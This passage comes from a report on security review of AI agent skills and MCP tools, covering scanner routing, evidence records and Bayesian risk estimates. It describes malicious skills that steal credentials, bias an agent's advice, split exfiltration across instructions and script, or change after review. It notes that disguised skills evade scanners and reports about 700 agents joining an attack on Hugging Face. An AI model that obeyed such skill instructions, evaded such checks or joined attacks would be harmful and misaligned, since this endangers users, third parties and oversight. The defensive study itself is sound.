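| Broad powers that the skill discloses | Capability analysis | Documentation that matches the skill's real access | The user, after reading an advisory |
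| Possible link between instructions and code | LLM judge with access to every file | A chain of steps that leads to a harmful result | The final reviewer of the whole skill |
| Failed or incomplete scan | The same detector, run again | A completed scan | The registry, which holds the skill until then |

### Three skills in the routing table

The taint tracker flags cloud-costs, a skill that steals credentials, and the alert goes to a sandbox. There the skill sends a decoy key to the attacker's server, so the registry has observed evidence of theft and blocks the skill. The legitimate skill research-lookup would also be flagged and sent to the sandbox, but the judge could clear it because it sends its key to the service that issued the key.

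An alert must be able to trigger a sandbox run even if the first detector's rating is mild. OpenClaw gives the example of csv-summarizer, a deliberately malicious test skill that prints every environment variable. In the sample results, Cisco's scanner rated it safe and SkillSpector gave it a score of 31, which means "caution". If only "do not install" results triggered a sandbox run, this skill would never be tested there.

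The second skill is the shopping assistant whose instructions tell the agent to favour one company's products. Code analysis finds nothing, and a sandbox log looks normal. An LLM judge can detect that the instruction conflicts with a promise of impartial advice. To confirm the problem, a reviewer can make the same shopping requests with and without the skill and compare the answers. A shop's own assistant might openly recommend the shop's goods, so the reviewer also has to check whether the skill discloses its preference to users.

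In the table, this finding goes to a human because automated scanners may not classify biased answers as a security problem. In Yang and colleagues' tests, skill-vetter detected instructions to favour one vendor but classed them as a quality issue. AI-Infra-Guard detected that a skill biased company valuations but dismissed this as a compliance issue.

The third skill is the report formatter whose instructions and script together send the user's documents to an outsider. If the registry routes the instructions to the LLM judge and the script to the code scanner, each detector clears its half, because saving and loading a settings file are both normal.

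A final step that receives only the detectors' findings can't correct this, because there are no findings to combine. It needs the files themselves so it can follow the settings from the instructions into the script. If the result is still unclear, an agent should perform the whole task in a sandbox, because running the script alone would skip the step in which the agent creates the settings file.

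ClawScan's judge has the access it needs to compare a skill's files. SkillSieve also compares files, but only for skills that Layer 1 has found suspicious. If both halves of a mixed attack look ordinary, Layer 1 may clear the skill, and SkillSieve then won't compare its files.

A final reviewer must also receive the complete files. Cisco's scanner leaves out content that exceeds its size limit for the language model. Yang and colleagues found 66 cases in which the scanner's LLM mode missed an attack entirely, and in 39 of them the size limit had excluded the main instructions.

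### What each record must keep

Evidence that passes between detectors needs a record that the next reviewer can check. Each finding should include at least:

- the source file and line, with a hash that identifies the exact version
- the tool and its version, including any language model it used
- the time of the scan
- whether the tool observed the behaviour or inferred it from the files.

Koc and colleagues recommend that future releases of their dataset preserve the version of each skill and scanner, the time of each run, and any model or policy version. Without these details, a reviewer can't tell whether a result changed because of the skill or the scanner.

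A scanner can give different verdicts on the same skill even when its settings are identical. Yang and colleagues ran SkillSpector three times with the same model on 129 skills that Liu and colleagues had originally labelled malicious. Its verdict changed at least once for 57% of them, and AI-Infra-Guard's changed for 64%. A registry that reruns these scanners should therefore keep every result, not just the latest one.

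A finding deserves more weight when the behaviour was observed than when it was inferred. In the framework by Truong-Le and colleagues, multipliers range from 0.45, for a suspicion without support in the skill's files, to 1.15, for observed behaviour that several independent records support. An agent's report that it refused to send a password doesn't count as evidence that it sent one, but the instruction to send it may still be evidence of intent if it appears in SKILL.md.

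SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, lets tools exchange such records in a common format. A SARIF file is machine-readable text with standard fields for the tool, rule, severity and location of each finding. Developers can add their own properties, such as whether the behaviour was observed in a sandbox. Truong-Le and colleagues' framework produces SARIF files, as does the version of AI-Infra-Guard that works with OpenClaw's scanning program.

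Tools can share a format but use its fields differently. Truong-Le and colleagues' SARIF report on research-lookup marks the theft accusation as an "error", SARIF's highest severity level. It also gives that level to findings that the sandbox detected no malware and that the installation command is harmless. A program that counted errors would treat all three as alarms. A registry therefore needs to define each level, and its final reviewer needs to see the message and the cited lines as well as the level.

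### Deployed, tested and proposed parts

ClawHub has deployed several scanners together with a final judge and Skill Cards. ClawHub says ClawScan does not execute skills, so that review does not include the sandbox checks in the routing table. Koc and colleagues consider sandbox testing the most accurate source of evidence but difficult to run across a whole registry.

Researchers have tested sandbox evidence and cascades on labelled skills. Hou and Yang have deployed SkillSieve as a chat bot on Feishu, but they report no accuracy figures for user-submitted skills. Truong-Le and colleagues' framework sends a skill to a human after three inconclusive rounds, but none of their 140 test skills needed this, so that route is untested. Signing on ClawHub and the routing table as a whole are still proposals.

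No published study appears to have made a controlled comparison between routing and running every detector on every skill. SkillSieve's test of its shortcut for malicious skills comes closest, but both versions it compared used the same first layer, so the test can't show what that layer misses. Truong-Le and colleagues varied the evidence given to their reasoning system, but they used the same kinds of evidence for every skill and did not test a rule for choosing which kinds to use.

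A fair comparison would test a system that runs every detector against one that follows the routing rules, using the same skills, detectors and final judge for both. It would measure recall for each type of attack, false alarms, time and cost. The skills would need to include mixed attacks whose separate parts look harmless, since routing by part is most likely to miss these.

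## What a clean or flagged result shows about safety

A user who sees a clean scan result beside a skill may reason that the scanner found nothing, so the skill is safe. That conclusion follows only if five things are true:

1. The detector examined every part of the skill that could cause harm.
2. It can recognise the kind of attack the skill might contain.
3. What it examined is what the agent will later run.
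4. Nobody deceived the detector.
5. A skill that isn't malicious is safe.

Any of these can be false while the other four are true.

### Parts and attacks that a scan misses

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that the security research team Cato CTRL built as a demonstration in December 2025. The skill offered to make GIF images. Its script downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, a program that encrypts a user's files for ransom, while returning normal output to the agent. Because the ransomware was never in the skill's folder, a scanner that read every file there would have examined the downloader but not the ransomware itself. The scanner could still have flagged the download, but many legitimate skills also download programs.

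A detector may miss an attack even when it reads the whole skill. In the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, AI-Infra-Guard caught nearly every payload attack but only about a third of the skills that bias or falsify an agent's answers. A clean result from it is therefore good evidence that a skill has no backdoor but poor evidence that its advice is impartial.

### How much a result changes the risk

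Recall reflects both problems, because a detector misses an attack whether it never read the relevant file or read it and saw nothing wrong. But the meaning of a result also depends on the false-positive rate and on how common malicious skills are. Bayes' rule combines the three. If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* is the detector's recall and *f* is its false-positive rate, then

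risk after a clean result = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

risk after a positive = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

In a registry of 100,000 skills, 1,000 of them malicious, a scanner with VirusTotal's rates in Guo and colleagues' benchmark (21.6% recall and 0.1% false positives) would flag 216 malicious skills and 99 benign ones. A flagged skill would therefore have a 69% chance of being malicious. The scanner would clear 784 malicious skills and 98,901 benign ones, so a clean result would lower a skill's risk of being malicious by only about a fifth, from 1% to 0.79%.

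Sentry's full scanner has the opposite strengths, with 98.4% recall and a 23.4% false positive rate. It would clear only 16 malicious skills along with 75,809 benign ones, so a clean result would lower the chance that a skill is malicious to about 0.02%. But it would flag 23,191 benign skills along with 984 malicious ones, so a flag would raise that chance only to about 4%.

The table also shows the results if only 1 skill in 1,000 is malicious.

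| Result | Risk if 1 in 100 skills is malicious | Risk if 1 in 1,000 is malicious |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before any scan | 1% | 0.1% |
| VirusTotal clean | 0.79% | 0.079% |
| VirusTotal positive | 69% | 18% |
| Sentry clean | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| Sentry positive | 4% | 0.4% |

At the lower rate, most of VirusTotal's positives would be false alarms. It would flag 22 malicious skills instead of 216, but about as many benign ones, because nearly all the skills are benign at either rate.

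Real rates of malicious skills vary even more widely, from the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed to the roughly 12% that Koi found during the ClawHavoc campaign. At 12%, a skill with a clean VirusTotal result would still have an almost 10% chance of being malicious, so a clean result can be far less reassuring during a campaign than at other times.

The figures also depend on uncertain error rates. VirusTotal's false-positive rate comes from only four false alarms, and sampling error alone could put the 69% anywhere from about 46% to 89%. For Sentry's scanner, the main uncertainty is its recall. If it caught 90% of malicious skills instead of 98.4%, the risk after a clean result would be six times as high, at 0.13%.

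### Changes after review and disguised skills

A scan describes a skill at one moment. Li and colleagues report that in June 2026, researchers at the company Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents through a skill whose files contained nothing malicious. The files never changed, but they referred to an outside web page where the harmful content appeared only after the skill had passed review. Air Security's researchers also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that about one in eight referred to outside instructions, with no reason to trust that those instructions would stay the same.

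Skills' own files change as well. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the histories of 84,200 skills on GitHub and found that 83.1% of successive changes came within a week of each other. This doesn't mean that a typical skill changes every week, since 58.5% of the skills had fewer than five changes after creation and the study left out skills with very short histories. Changes tend to come in bursts, which the researchers attribute to developers adjusting skills after early use. If so, a scan goes out of date fastest when a skill is new, which is also when its publisher's record is least informative.

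The user's approval usually survives such changes because, as Li and colleagues explain, it applies to a skill's identity rather than to one version of its contents. The system proposed in *Agent Skill Security* (2026) treats every update as a new submission, and the registry checks its origin, dependencies and permissions again before replacing the old version. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) also covers agents that rewrite their own skills. Under its rules, a loaded skill stays fixed for the whole session, a human must approve any edit, and the edited skill must pass verification again before the next session.

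Rescanning solves part of the problem. ClawHub's daily scans can catch a harmful update or an old skill whose malware antivirus engines have only just begun to detect. But a rescan that reads only the skill's files would not detect a changed web page, and a registry's scans don't reach copies that users have already installed. Li and colleagues describe a malicious skill on Skills.sh that gathered more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The hosting platforms removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of learning about them, but copies remained on other sites and on users' machines, and the skill format has no mechanism for recalling them.

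Comparing scans before and after an update is also a poor way to tell whether the update made a skill safer. Huang and colleagues examined 876 changes developers had made to improve security. The number of serious findings from Cisco's scanner fell after 15.2% of these changes, rose after 12.5% and stayed the same after the rest. Snyk's findings fell after 10.8% and rose after 7.3%. Some of the changes may have done little for security, but the scanners may also have missed real improvements. The number also could not fall for a skill that had no serious findings at the start.

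An agent can record a hash of the skill when the user approves it and refuse to run files that no longer match, so the approval doesn't carry over to later updates. If the skill also names an exact version of every package it installs, it won't install a package release that came out after the review. Li and colleagues think naming exact versions takes skill authors almost no effort, yet almost all the skills with declared dependencies in Pandey and colleagues' study left at least one version open.

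The burden of fixed versions falls mainly on users, who must approve each update or go without it, even when it repairs a security flaw. Li and colleagues suggest asking for approval again only when a change is large enough to matter, but even a one-line change can be harmful. A fixed version also keeps anything the original scan missed. A hash of the skill's files does not cover a web page that the agent reads later, so the hash would have stayed the same throughout Air Security's test.

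MCP tools are harder to pin to one version. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a provider alters an approved tool for the worse. *ETDI* (2025) points out that the user may get no new approval request if the tool's name and version number look the same. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), the protocol has no way to tie a tool description to a version, and *MCP-38* (2026) adds that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. An agent could store a hash of each description and stop if the text changed. However, a server's operator can also change the code without changing the description, and the hash would not reveal that.

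Even if nothing changes after the review, an attacker may have prepared the skill to get past it. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes a 2026 experiment in which disguised versions of real malicious skills passed most install-time scanners. The recall figures in the Bayes calculations come from a benchmark that was not designed to defeat particular scanners, so the risk after a clean result is probably higher when an attacker is trying to evade them.

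### A clean skill and the agent that uses it

A clean result from a complete, correct and current scan would show that a skill isn't malicious, but not that it's safe in the sense most people mean, because a carelessly written skill can also cause harm. Huang and colleagues found that only 35.2% of skills include steps for checking results, and 49.6% include instructions for handling failures. A non-malicious skill for tidying a folder could therefore lead an agent to delete the wrong files and carry on, unless the agent checks its work without being told to.

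The outcome also depends on which agent uses the skill. Li and colleagues cite tests in which different models responded differently to the same malicious skills, so one user's agent may refuse an instruction that another user's agent obeys. A scanner that examines only the skill can't predict whether a particular agent will obey the instruction.

An agent can also do harm without a malicious add-on. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harmful conduct came from the agents themselves, so clean scans of all their add-ons would not have ruled it out.

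To judge an agent, someone has to test it with the tools, permissions and tasks it will have, and then monitor it in use. Its skills still need to be scanned, because even a well-behaved agent can set off an attack by running a script without reading the code, as in the GIF demonstration.

### When to block, review or restrict

An incomplete detector is still worth running. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected in the wild. If 1 skill in 100 were malicious and attackers kept uploading skills like those, a clean VirusTotal result would lower the chance that a skill is malicious to 0.12%, and a positive would raise it to about 90%. These figures would hold only once the antivirus engines could recognise the campaign. But checking a file against known malware takes very little effort, so a registry can block old attacks this way and focus on new ones.

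Whether a positive justifies an automatic block depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that letting a malicious skill through is *k* times as bad as blocking a benign one, and that a flagged skill has probability *q* of being malicious. Allowing the skill then has an expected cost of *kq*, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *q*. Blocking is the better choice when

*q* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

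If *k* is 10, the registry should block a skill when its risk is above about 9%. A skill that VirusTotal flags is above this threshold, with a risk of 69% if 1 in 100 skills are malicious and 18% if 1 in 1,000 are. A skill that Sentry's scanner flags is below it in both cases. At 1 in 100, blocking everything Sentry's scanner flagged would remove about 24 benign skills for each malicious one. Setting *k* at 100 would justify this, but the threshold would then fall just below 1%, and the registry should also block every skill it hasn't scanned, because each has a 1% risk.

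Blocking on a VirusTotal positive is justified only if the false-positive rate is very low. At the 4.4% rate in Koc and colleagues' data, a flagged skill would have only about a 5% chance of being malicious, too low to justify a block when *k* is 10. But that rate counts "suspicious" ratings as positives, and these trigger only a warning under the policy OpenClaw announced in February 2026. A registry should therefore measure the precision of each rating separately and block automatically only on those that meet its standard.

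Some evidence can justify a block without any such estimate, for example an exact match with known malware or a decoy key that reaches an attacker's server. A registry may also have grounds to block a skill that no scanner flagged, as ClawHub did for about a quarter of its malicious verdicts.

Positives that fall short of the standard need review. If 1 skill in 100 were malicious, about 1 in 25 of Sentry's positives would be malicious, compared with 1 in 100 skills chosen at random. If 1 skill in 1,000 were malicious, only about 1 in 240 positives would be, so the registry would need further evidence, such as a sandbox run, to decide which skills reviewers should read first.

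A missing or outdated result gives no reason to change the estimate of a skill's risk, so it shouldn't count as clean. In Koc and colleagues' dataset, 1,580 skills had no VirusTotal result and another 233 had an outdated one.

Limits on what the agent may do are still needed after a clean result, because small risks add up across skills. Suppose a user installs 20 skills at random from a registry where 1 in 100 is malicious. The chance of installing at least one malicious skill is about 18% with no scan, 15% if VirusTotal has cleared all 20, and 0.4% if Sentry's scanner has. Limits also reduce the damage from later changes to a skill and from the agent's own mistakes, neither of which a scan can predict.

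For example, cloud-costs can't steal cloud keys if the agent can't open the folder that holds them. If the agent is allowed to connect only to OpenRouter, research-lookup still works but can't send the key anywhere else. Harmless skills with broad powers need limits too. A user who wants granola to copy meeting notes can give it access to only those notes and a single output folder.

The software that runs the agent has to enforce these limits, because a skill's own declaration may have no effect. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes a skill's list of allowed tools into account, but Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents ignores it. The same skill can run in an isolated environment on one Anthropic product and with the user's full privileges on another. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of the field, lists eight safeguards that a defensible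 deployment needs, including scanning skills before admission and containing them while they run.

Li and colleagues also suggest making the agent's configuration files read-only unless the user approves a change. A skill that alters an agent's settings or standing instructions can keep influencing the agent after the user removes the skill.

Limits can stop legitimate skills from working, and they don't prevent every kind of harm. A document tool, for example, may need to read and write files throughout a project, and isolation would break it. Limits also wouldn't stop the biased shopping assistant, because an agent needs no special permission to recommend the wrong product.
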